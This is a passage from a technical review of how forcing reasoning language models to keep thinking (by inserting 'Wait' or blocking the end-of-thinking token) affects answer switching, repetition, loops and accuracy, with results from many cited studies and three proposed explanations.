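A natural "wait" is also some evidence of an error in the reasoning. When Kou and colleagues planted an arithmetic mistake in the reasoning, the fully trained OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences 73.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the reasoning was correct. The software that forces a "Wait" inserts it whether or not there is an error.

The effect of a "wait" also depends on where it appears. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), a "wait" usually moves the reasoning forward if it comes before the model's probability of the right answer jumps. After the jump, the model is usually double-checking or summarizing. A forced "Wait" is inserted when the model is ready to finish, so on questions the model has already solved, it comes after the jump. Whether it does harm there depends on how often the extra check changes the answer.

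### How often unforced models change their answers

To measure answer switching, researchers need the model's answer at two or more points in the trace. They can look for candidate answers in the trace or probe the model. To probe it, they copy the trace up to some point, end the thinking, prompt for an answer and discard the copy, so the original trace continues undisturbed.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used the first approach on eight reasoning models and five math benchmarks, with 3,427 responses per model. A language model extracted the candidate answers, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample. More than 90% of the passages between consecutive candidate answers left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy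 by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often a model loses a right answer by continuing to think. At each point t in a trace, they define the "commitment", π_t, as the probability that the answer would be right if the model stopped there, and the "verdict", Φ_t, as the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. The difference, π_t − Φ_t, is the accuracy the model is expected to lose by continuing. If it is negative, continuing is expected to help.

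They probed a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation for its answer every 512 tokens on MATH-500. On 379 problems, it had the right answer at one or more probes within the first 2,048 tokens. They sampled four continuations from the first such probe on each problem and let the model choose when to stop. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer on 348 of the 379 problems.

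The losses clustered in a few problems. On the 12 problems where the original trace had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% on the rest. A striking example of a model abandoning a right answer may therefore reflect an unusual problem rather than typical behavior.

Other measurements give much higher rates. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) probed image-reasoning models after every line of their traces and counted a loss whenever any earlier probe had given the right answer but the final answer was wrong. This happened on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. Each trace had dozens of probes, so some of the early right answers must be lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter more on multiple-choice questions, where the rate was lower. That is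 a fair point, but if the free-form questions were also harder and produced longer traces, the model had more chances to reach the right answer and then lose it.

### When falling accuracy isn't switching

Accuracy often falls as natural traces get longer, which can happen even when models aren't abandoning right answers. Suppose four traces are still running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50% without any answer changing.

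Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects. Let A(T) be 1 if the answer at T tokens is right and 0 if it is wrong, let τ be the length at which a trace ends, and let M(T) be the accuracy among traces still running at T. Then, for a later point T′,

M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | τ ≥ T′] + (E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T]).

The first term measures how answers change within the same set of traces from T to T′. The part in parentheses measures the effect of other traces finishing and dropping out.

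For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changes of answer raised it by 8.5 points, while traces dropping out lowered it by 16.8. In all six models tested, accuracy held steady or improved among the traces that kept going. These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, working on math.

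Forced continuation removes the dropout effect when the experimenter scores every question at every setting. If accuracy then falls, the model has lost right answers, unless some runs hit the token limit before answering. Accuracy curves for natural and forced traces can therefore show a similar decline for different reasons.

### A planted correction

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model abandon a correct answer. At 90 of the points where it had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and named a specific wrong answer. This is a much stronger push than "Wait" alone.

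When the researchers asked for an answer immediately after the insertion, 32.2% of answers were right and 64.4% matched the planted answer. When they let the model continue until it stopped on its own, only 5.0% of final answers matched the planted answer and 93.6% were right, compared with 94.4% right without the insertion.

The same insertion can therefore seem very harmful or harmless, depending on when the experimenter reads the answer. This matters when forcing a trace to an exact length, because the cutoff may come just after a "Wait", before the model has resolved its doubt. If the model decides when to stop after the last insertion, it has time to recover. On a math problem it can recover by redoing the calculation, but it is unclear how it would recover when the doubt is about a refusal.

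### How often forced models change their answers

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, ran one of the longest tests of forced revision. They took finished solutions to 90 AIME problems, removed the final answer and appended either "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave a higher probability. After 40 of these steps, the solutions were almost three times their original length.

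Every model corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong answers. The 32- and 14-billion-parameter R1 distillations kept their original wrong answer about 70% of the time, and their accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated. The reasoning model QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation lost more right answers than they gained, so their accuracy fell steadily. QwQ kept its original wrong answer only 32% of the time but rarely corrected it, so it mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

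This suggests that forcing makes some models switch answers more often without making them better at finding mistakes. The comparison can't show precisely how much forcing increases switching, because Kang and colleagues counted changes between neighboring candidate answers, while Zeng and colleagues compared answers with the original across many forced steps.

Guojun Wu's *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (July 2025) examines individual answers under repeated insertions of "Wait". Wu tested five models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024: s1, the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation, DeepSeek-V3, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The study covered up to seven insertions for s1 and two for each of the others.

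With few insertions, s1's accuracy looked steady, but the set of problems it solved changed. With one "Wait", it solved one problem and failed another, and with two, it did the reverse. Its score rose at the fourth insertion and fell at the fifth, and the later fluctuations came from a single problem on which it kept changing its answer. The R1 distillation also alternated between right and wrong answers on one problem. The larger Qwen model lost one right answer after the first "Wait", then recovered it and corrected two others after the second. DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Qwen model kept all their right answers and changed a few wrong ones, but only to other wrong answers.

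Wu illustrates the oscillation with a simpler question, whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model first chose 9.11. After one "Wait" it lined up the decimals and correctly chose 9.8, but after a second it went back to 9.11. An experimenter who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell from such a sequence when to stop inserting "Wait".

Wu let a model finish its response, appended "Wait" and sent the whole conversation back, so the model could still see its finished answer, as it would if a user had questioned it. This is not quite forced continuation, which blocks the end-of-thinking token inside the trace. Three of the models are also ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models. The exception is s1, for which Wu used already public outputs that presumably came from the standard procedure.

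*When More Thinking Hurts* examines 80 cases in which forcing turned a 32-billion-parameter R1 model's right answer to an AIME problem into a wrong one. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer of 220, then questioned the boundary cases and settled on 198. In 16 cases it tried a second method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 the text had degraded.

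These cases are more useful than the study's overall counts of switches, which don't match the study's own definition. The study defines the counts as covering every change from a given token budget up to 16,000, so they should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the count of right answers turning wrong grows from 31 at a starting budget of 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, where no later budget remains.

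### A settled answer and the model's own stop

Two experiments from late 2026 found that stopping a model as soon as its answer settles lowers its accuracy, even if most later thinking leaves the answer unchanged.

Vitenko let Qwen3-1.7B think about 387 questions, asked it for an answer at each paragraph break, and paused it when four answers in a row agreed. Returning the repeated answer at that point scored 13.7 points lower than letting the model keep thinking until it stopped on its own. Ending the thinking there and letting the model write a normal final answer scored 3.9 points lower.

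The model's thinking ended at the same token in both conditions, so the difference of almost 10 points between them must come from how the software obtained the answer. A normal final answer, unlike a quick probe, gives the model room for some more working. The thinking the model missed accounts for only about 3.9 points.

*CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Accuracy was 46.0% at the point where successive trial answers first agreed, and 56.4% when the model continued until it stopped on its own. The 46.0% figure again came from a probe, so the way the answer was requested may also explain part of the 10.4-point gap.

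These gains are consistent with the losses that Zhou and colleagues found. Their tests started only from points where the model already had the right answer, so further reasoning could only keep it or lose it. Vitenko's and Liu's tests also included wrong answers that the model had settled on, which further reasoning could correct.

Some of the later thinking was unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues suppressed "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" after the answers agreed, the model used 19.9% fewer tokens after that point and reached about the same accuracy. Vitenko altered the model's internal activations, which cut the later thinking by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points. The interval runs from −3.2 to +2.7, so a real loss is possible.

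Both experiments found that more thinking gave better answers, but they compared cutting a model off early with letting it stop by itself, so they don't show whether forcing it past its own stopping point helps. Suppose a model's answer settles at 2,000 tokens and the model stops by itself at 5,000. The experiments show that the 3,000 tokens in between helped on average, but they didn't test the effect of forcing the model to continue to 8,000.

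Those further tokens may also help less because, by the time the model stops, it has usually made the checks that were likely to find a mistake, and the remaining errors are harder for it to fix. The available results fit this explanation. In Wu's repeated runs, the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation scored 77.8% with zero, one and two insertions. Forcing lowered the AIME scores of the smaller R1 distillations that Aghajohari and colleagues tested.

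### Repetition after "Wait"

Wu measured repetition by running AIME 2024 three times at a sampling temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and zero means greedy decoding.) One DeepSeek-V3 run produced nonsense, so that model's figures come from two runs. The table compares each response with the previous one, and its column for identical responses counts only exact copies. All figures are percentages.

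| Model | Same answer after first "Wait" | Same answer after second "Wait" | Second forced response identical to first | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 2 "Wait"s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.0 | 98.3 | 86.7 | 28.3, 30.0, 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 85.6 | 87.8 | 12.0 | 13.3, 14.4, 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 70.0 | 82.0 | 1.1 | 15.6, 16.7, 18.9 |
| R1 distillation, 32B | 98.9 | 97.8 | 55.6 | 77.8, 77.8, 77.8 |

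After the first "Wait", between 70% and 98.9% of answers were unchanged. The share of responses that repeated the previous one word for word varied much more, from 1.1% to 86.7%. So an unchanged answer can come from copying or from new work that reaches the same result. The smaller Qwen model usually kept its answer but rarely copied its text. The R1 distillation gave an identical response more than half the time, and in about 42% of cases it wrote something different but reached the same answer.

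Many of the copies looked like checking because the model opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" before repeating the same solution. Since these repeated tokens are counted as reasoning, an experiment that forces a model from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens may double the length of the trace while adding little or no new thought.

Wu tried to stop the copying by raising the temperature to about 2, close to the maximum the models' interfaces allowed. Exact copies fell from 86.7% to 3.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and disappeared for both Qwen models. But the accuracy of the initial response also fell, from 28.3% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3, from 13.3% to zero for the smaller Qwen model and from 15.6% to 1.7% for the larger one. The R1 distillation lost only about 4 points, but it still copied 46.7% of its responses. Three of the four models kept their answer after the first "Wait" at least 70% of the time,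 so the higher temperature changed the wording more than the answers. Penalizing repeated words didn't work either, because the models were repeating whole responses rather than single sentences.

The finished response stayed in the context, which probably made copying easier, so these rates may be lower when forcing happens inside a trace. Testing this would require the same measurement on traces where the end-of-thinking token was blocked.

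### Loops without forcing

Reasoning models also get stuck in loops on their own. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 unforced responses to each AIME 2024 and 2025 problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ, the larger model whose traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest. Raising the temperature removed most of the looping, but the small models' responses remained longer than their teacher's.

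Pipis and colleagues attribute much of this repetition to the student model's imperfect imitation of its teacher. Suppose that in the teacher's traces the next step is a real advance 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right advance from four other possible ones, it learns to give each of the five a probability of 14% (0.7 ÷ 5), while the restatement keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement every time. Once the text begins to repeat, the model also assigns a higher probability to further repetition.

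An exact-match measure detects such loops late. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for loops called LoopBench, found that models repeat the same ideas before they repeat the same words. In one of Pipis and colleagues' examples, a model kept deriving the same fact about pairs of letters in different words, then repeated a single statement over and over.

A cruder measure is whether the model stops thinking before it reaches the token limit. *Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, July 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation on 200 AIME problems, using greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished thinking in 56.5% of runs, and 96.5% of those answers were right. In the other 43.5%, it was still thinking at the limit, and only 11.5% of the answers were right.

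Oladri and colleagues link these unfinished runs to the loops that Pipis and colleagues describe, but a run can reach the limit without looping. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation normally writes about 17,000 tokens on AIME problems, so some of the unfinished runs may just have needed more tokens.

Even so, natural looping complicates any comparison with forced traces. Models tend to loop by themselves when they are small and distilled, when problems are hard and when temperatures are low, and these conditions are common in forcing experiments. An experimenter who sees repetition after six insertions needs an unforced run at the same temperature to know how much of it the insertions caused. Loops can also end up in the naturally long traces used for comparison. Forcing software acts only when a model tries to stop, so a model that loops without ever trying to stop produces a very long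 trace that counts as natural. A set of "naturally long" traces can therefore be full of repetition unless someone filters it.

The two sets of results cannot be compared directly because they are based on different measures of repetition. If a model copies its solution after each of two insertions, a sentence that occurred once will occur three times, far fewer than the 20 repetitions that Pipis and colleagues require. Applying their count to forced traces and comparing successive passages in natural traces would make the results comparable.

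### Off-topic drift

There is very little evidence that forcing makes models wander off the question. None of the experiments described here measured how often forced traces leave the topic or compared that rate with unforced traces. Wu read responses and found repetition rather than changes of subject. *When More Thinking Hurts* hand-coded 80 cases, and the only category likely to include off-topic text is the 10 with degraded text. All 80 were cases where the answer had changed, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate.

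The word "drift" is common in this literature, but it usually means something other than straying from the subject. Zhou and colleagues use it for the expected change in the probability that the current answer is right. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), it means a change in traits such as self-interest after further training.

The nearest measurement comes from visual puzzles. *StemBind* (2026) tracks "correspondence drift", in which the model fails to connect a rule correctly to the particular puzzle. In unforced thinking traces, this error occurred 15.1 times per 100 items in the shortest third of traces, 21.8 in the middle third and 30.4 in the longest, compared with 13.8 for direct answers without thinking. Harder puzzles may have caused both the longer traces and the errors. This error also differs from drifting away from the puzzle,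 because a model that misapplies a rule is still working on it.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts several kinds of bad reasoning into the trace, including a passage that works on a different question, such as one about photosynthesis. This tests whether a model can return to the original question, but doesn't measure how often it would leave the topic unprompted.

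An experimenter could measure off-topic drift directly with a fairly simple test: have people label whether each passage in forced and unforced traces for the same questions still concerns the question, without telling them which traces were forced. Comparing passages at the same distance from the start would control for trace length. The labels should also separate copied text from new text, because a trace that keeps repeating its solution would otherwise count as entirely on topic.

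## Why forcing changes the outcome: three explanations

Forcing a model to continue a few times often raises its accuracy, but forcing it a large number of times usually lowers it. One explanation is that forcing spreads the model's answers more widely, which helps at first and hurts later. Another is that the word inserted to keep the model reasoning acts as a hint that the reasoning contains an error. A third is that the point where a model stops on its own carries information about when more thinking would help, and forcing discards that information. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, including how closely a forced trace should resemble a natural one.

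### Spreading out the answers

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a deliberately simple model. An answer is a point on a number line, and the language model's answers to a question follow a bell curve with mean μ_π and variance σ_π². The reward for an answer follows a second bell curve, which peaks at the best answer, μ_r, and has variance σ_r². The expected reward adds up the reward for every possible answer y, weighted by how often the model gives it:

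E[r] = ∫ r(y) π(y) dy

There is a shortcut for this integral. Draw one number from each bell curve and subtract one from the other. The difference also follows a bell curve, whose mean is the distance d between the two means and whose variance is the sum s = σ_r² + σ_π². The integral equals the height of this new curve at zero, where the two numbers coincide:

E[r] = (2πs)^(−1/2) · exp(−d²/2s)

(Here π is the ordinary constant, 3.14…) In this picture, forcing leaves the model's average answer unchanged and only increases σ_π², and therefore s. A larger s raises the exponential factor because more of the model's answers reach the region where the reward is high. Ghosal and colleagues call this the coverage effect. A larger s also lowers the factor in front because the answers are spread more thinly, which they call dilution. The expected reward peaks at s = d², where the derivative of the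 logarithm of E[r], −1/(2s) + d²/(2s²), is zero.

When d = 2, the expected reward is about 0.010 at s = 0.5, 0.121 at s = 4 and 0.088 at s = 16. It rises about twelvefold and then falls by about a quarter, even though the model's average answer stays the same distance from the best one. If the average answer is already close enough to the best one that d² is below σ_r², s starts past the peak, and any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

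To test whether forcing spreads answers, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy. Entropy is zero when all the samples agree. With natural logarithms, it is 3.0 for 20 equally likely answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 without forcing to 2.79 at an average of 6,136 thinking tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 without forcing to 0.12 at 4,983 tokens, where accuracy was 1.5 points higher. At 16,109 tokens, entropy was 3.0 and accuracy had fallen below its starting level. Entropy also rose in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

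Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion produced by randomness. Their data are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. Entropy grew with the number of insertions, but each insertion also gave the model another chance to find a mistake. A model that was correcting its errors could also give more varied answers for a while, because only some samples would have moved to the corrected answer. "Illusion" is also too strong a word for the gains themselves, since the model does answer more questions correctly, although the belief that it now reasons better may be an illusion.

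Another problem with the entropy figures is that they measure only how much the answer varies after one fixed trace, whereas σ_π² in the model should also include variation between traces. Forcing could make answers more varied within each trace while making different traces lead to the same answer more often.

The highest figure is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy. A model that is right with probability p, and has K possible wrong answers, has an entropy of at most

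−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln K

Accuracy at 16,109 tokens is 78.3%. With p at that value, an entropy of 3.0 would require roughly 90,000 equally likely wrong answers if the paper uses natural logarithms, or about 1,300 if it uses base 2. The entropy therefore probably reflects something besides the choice of answer, such as differences in wording.

The largest gain is also hard to explain by spreading. When light forcing raised GSM8K accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3%, it must have corrected about 29% of the wrong answers, and more if it made any right answers wrong. A GSM8K answer must be exactly right to count, so randomly changing a wrong number would rarely produce the right one. Spreading could produce such a gain only if, on many of the questions the model got wrong, the right answer was already nearly as likely as the answer it gave.

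If forcing only spreads out the model's answers, its most common answer should stay the same. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 60% of samples and the right answer in 30% without forcing. Spreading might change these shares to 45% and 35%. Accuracy would rise by 5 points, but a vote among many samples would still produce the wrong answer. If forcing instead led the model to find its mistake, the right answer would become more common than the wrong one on some questions, and voting would also become more accurate. Ghosal and colleagues held votes only among unforced traces, and none of the other experiments described here compared votes with and without forcing.

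### A hint that something is wrong

An inserted "Wait" may affect the answer more by suggesting that the reasoning so far could be wrong than by making the model think longer. Muennighoff and colleagues twice prevented s1-32B from ending its reasoning, and varied only the string inserted each time. The table gives the accuracy for each string in percent.

| Condition | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
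|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Two blocked stops, no string | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Two blocked stops, "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Two blocked stops, "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Two blocked stops, "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that "Wait" generally works best, but its lead over "Hmm" is a single AIME problem. When the model was forced to continue with no string inserted, it answered 14 fewer MATH-500 questions and five fewer GPQA questions correctly than it did without forcing. Inserting "Wait" brought the MATH-500 score back to its unforced level and added nine correct GPQA answers compared with inserting nothing. Forcing alone didn't help, so the string must have contributed something. But the traces may also have differed in length between conditions, and the paper doesn't report what the model wrote when it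 had to continue without a string.

Ringel and colleagues measured the effect of different strings more precisely, taking six samples for each of the 1,209 problems in a corrected version of GSM8K. They tested three R1 distillations with up to three forced continuations. Besides the usual words, they tried an explicit instruction ("Critique your previous step and try again") and their learned continue-thinking token. The standard errors were all below 0.7 points.

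| Inserted string | 1.5B model | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no forcing) | 78.1 | 88.8 | 78.4 |
| "Alternatively" | 78.8 | 89.3 | 79.8 |
| "Hmm" | 79.5 | 91.2 | 85.2 |
| "Wait" | 80.1 | 91.7 | 84.9 |
| Explicit critique | 76.1 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Learned token | 83.7 | 94.9 | 93.8 |

The instruction to critique the previous step had almost no effect on the two larger models and slightly hurt the smallest, although it should have worked at least as well as "Hmm" if the models were responding to the meaning of the inserted text. A plausible reason is that these models' own traces are full of words like "wait" but rarely contain instructions from someone else. The hint seems to work because the model learned in training to take a second look after certain words.

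The learned token strengthened this habit. Ringel and colleagues started it from the vector for "Wait" and trained it on 40,000 math problems. The model's first words after the trained token were often about checking or reconsidering. In one example, a farmer sells 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen, and the model had calculated weekly earnings of $7,938. After the token, the model wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the correct answer, $294. The training didn't reward doubt as such, but the resulting token can act as a stronger expression of doubt. The token also made traces longer, so its advantage may come partly from extra thinking.

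Spreading alone does not easily explain the changes in individual answers. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was wrong without forcing but right with the learned token in 7% of cases, and the reverse happened in 2%. Forcing therefore corrected about a third of the model's wrong answers and spoiled only about 3% of its right ones. Random changes would be unlikely to favor correct answers this much. However, this token was trained to produce correct answers, and an ordinary "Wait" might do worse.

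Inserted strings can also change how a model formats its answers, which can look like a change in reasoning. When a script counted only answers in the requested format, "Wait" appeared to lower the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 62.9%. When another language model graded the answers that the script couldn't parse, "Wait" raised the score from 78.1% to 80.1%. The same change in grading shrank the learned token's gain from almost 15 points to less than 6.

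The most direct test of whether "Wait" activates checking comes from models without reasoning training. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

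A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own response instead of a user's message. For example, a fall from 60% to 15% is a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and "But" and "However" helped less. With its thinking mode off, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recovered from 11.7% of its planted errors without "Wait" and 86.8% with it. With its thinking mode on, it recovered from 84.3% without any added word.

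These models evidently could correct the errors, since a single word was enough to make them do so. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no correction words, while the typical example contains 30 in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which may explain why "Wait" adds much less to a model that already checks its work.

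Tsui also examined the internal activations of two of the models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The activations differed consistently depending on whether an error was in a user's message or in the model's own output. Shifting them toward the state for an error in a user's message made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" also greatly increased correction but hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some way other than making the model treat its own text as someone else's. Tsui suggests that the model learned from its earliest training text to associate such words with re-evaluation.

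In the main experiments, every response contained an error, so the hint that something was wrong was always right. Forced continuation gives the same hint even when the reasoning is correct.

Before reasoning models were common, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) challenged ten chat models on their answers to classification questions. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. After "Are you sure?", they changed 25% of their right answers and 36% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 8 points. When the challenge began with "I don't think so", they changed 54% of their right answers and 69% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 23 points.

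Those few extra words contained no information about the question, yet they roughly doubled the number of changes, so the implied verdict must have had a large effect of its own. The models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they were not responding at random. But they were responding to a user, whom training may have taught them to please, while a "Wait" inside a trace doesn't come from a user. The experiment's flip rates therefore probably don't apply to forced traces.

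If words of doubt trigger extra checking, removing them should shorten traces. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, makes it almost impossible for the model to produce any token containing one of 17 listed words, such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check". These are the AIME 2025 results for three models trained with reinforcement learning, averaged over five runs:

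| Model | Accuracy without and with NoWait | Average tokens without and with NoWait |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 → 68.0 | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3 → 62.7 | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7 → 64.4 | 14,987 → 12,930 |

With these words banned, the traces became 14% to 31% shorter, and the changes in accuracy were small enough to be noise on a 30-problem exam. The words therefore lead to a lot of unnecessary thinking. But a model can check its work without them. In one example, Qwen3-32B still tested its solution against the original equations. NoWait also bans ordinary words such as "any", "now" and "other", so some of its effect may come from making the models write unnaturally.

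By contrast, the distilled Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 when the words were banned. Wang and colleagues infer that distilled models depend more on these words, though the distilled models were also smaller than the ones trained with reinforcement learning. If they are right, an inserted "Wait" may also affect the distilled models used in most forcing experiments more than it would affect a model trained extensively on its own outputs.

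If the hint explanation is right, a string that implies doubt should cause more revisions than a neutral or reassuring one, even when the number of blocked stops and the amount of added thinking stay the same. Existing evidence tests this only in part. Kou and colleagues found more revisions after "Wait" than after "Next", but they inserted the words in the middle of the reasoning. Muennighoff's and Ringel's teams inserted strings where the model tried to stop, but they didn't match trace lengths or try a reassuring string.

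### The stop as information

A model's attempt to stop may be evidence that more thinking won't help. Reinforcement learning could train a model to stop when its answer is likely to be right, and forcing it to continue would then override a useful signal.

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this knowledge in a model's next-token probabilities. At each step, their search method extends several reasoning traces with each of their most likely next tokens, then keeps the traces with the highest average log-probability per token so far. A trace is complete when the end-of-thinking token appears among its most likely next tokens.

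They tested the method on 100 MATH-500 questions with the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation. Ordinary sampling answered 84% correctly and used 3,419 tokens on average. The search, which kept four traces at a time, answered 92% correctly and used 2,609. As they widened the search, the end-of-thinking token consistently ranked first among the candidates when it appeared.

A second version of the search, which chose traces by the probability of the latest token alone, is more relevant to forcing. It varied how highly the model had to rank the end-of-thinking token before the search accepted a stop. Accuracy was 79% when the search accepted a stop as soon as the token was among the eight most likely next tokens, 82% when the token had to be in the top six, and 89% when it had to be in the top four. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the higher a model ranks the end-of-thinking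 token, the better the moment is to stop.

Huang and colleagues' claim that models "implicitly know" when to stop is stronger than this evidence supports. The search that scored 92% also produced different reasoning from ordinary sampling, so part of its gain may come from better reasoning rather than better stopping points.

The same paper also found that models often stop late under ordinary sampling. In one example, a model had the correct answer after 500 tokens but wrote another 452 before it ended its thinking. More than half of the samples contained further steps after the right answer first appeared. Some of this extra text is useful, since experiments by Vitenko and by Liu and colleagues found that stopping when answers first agree lowers accuracy. The point where a model stops on its own is therefore a useful but imprecise sign that it has reasoned enough.

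Forcing also puts a model in situations that its training rarely covered. If the model nearly always stops at a certain point, it gets very little training on how to continue from there. Its training may have included many traces of 20,000 tokens, but few in which it had finished at 5,000 and then continued.

### When an inserted stop doesn't stop the reasoning

The reverse intervention, inserting the end-of-thinking token early, gives some support to this idea. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that the inserted token doesn't always make the model stop reasoning and answer, as it would if it worked like a switch. They tested four models on five benchmarks with two methods that insert the token when the model's trial answers look confident or consistent. In some runs, the model kept reasoning in the part of its output meant for the answer, then produced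 a second end-of-thinking token of its own. They call this spurious termination.

Averaged over the benchmarks, spurious termination occurred in 34% and 23% of QwQ-32B's runs with the two methods, and in 16% and 28% of runs of the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation. The rate was below 3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Size can't be the only cause, because the two 14-billion-parameter models had very different rates.

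Koh and colleagues never saw a second end-of-thinking token when the model had chosen to stop by itself. When they inserted the token early on MATH-500, the R1 distillation rarely produced a second one if they had cut less than a fifth of its reasoning, but did so about 40% of the time if they had cut more than nine tenths. Across benchmarks, this model tended to write more before its second stop when the early exit had removed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67). It was apparently writing much of the reasoning it would have written anyway. On AIME 2024 with one early-exit method, the runs with a second stop had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" before that stop, while the final answer after it took only 463 tokens.

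This continued reasoning was often useful. Koh and colleagues increased the attention that later tokens paid to the inserted end-of-thinking token, which made the model more likely to move on to its answer. One of their methods reduced spurious termination in the 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation from 16.3% to 3.8% and cut the output after the inserted token by about half. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%, but accuracy on the 99 MATH-500 questions where the model had previously kept reasoning fell from 91.9% to 79.8%.

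Koh and colleagues also blocked the end-of-thinking token after the early exit, so the model couldn't produce a second one. The output after the exit grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. This resembles forced continuation, but the model was already in the answer part of its output, and the software inserted no word such as "Wait".

These results suggest that the end-of-thinking token works well only when the model is ready to stop. Likewise, deleting the token when a model is ready to answer may not restart productive reasoning. The model might instead restate its solution, as the models in Wu's experiments often did. Koh and colleagues didn't test forced continuation inside the trace, so this remains a hypothesis.

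Spurious termination also affects experiments that shorten traces. If a researcher cuts a trace at 1,000 tokens, the model may continue reasoning for thousands more in its answer. Counting only the tokens before the cut would then make the model seem to need less reasoning than it does.

If the stop carries information, blocking it should do more harm when the model gives the end-of-thinking token a high probability than a low one, even with the same inserted word and amount of extra text. Neither spreading nor the hint alone implies this prediction, and none of the experiments described here tested it. The closest, by Nogueira and colleagues, blocked stops only when the model was uncertain of its answer and still found little benefit. But a model that is uncertain of its answer can give the end-of-thinking token a high probability, for example when it can't solve the problem.

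### What each explanation would mean for a refusal

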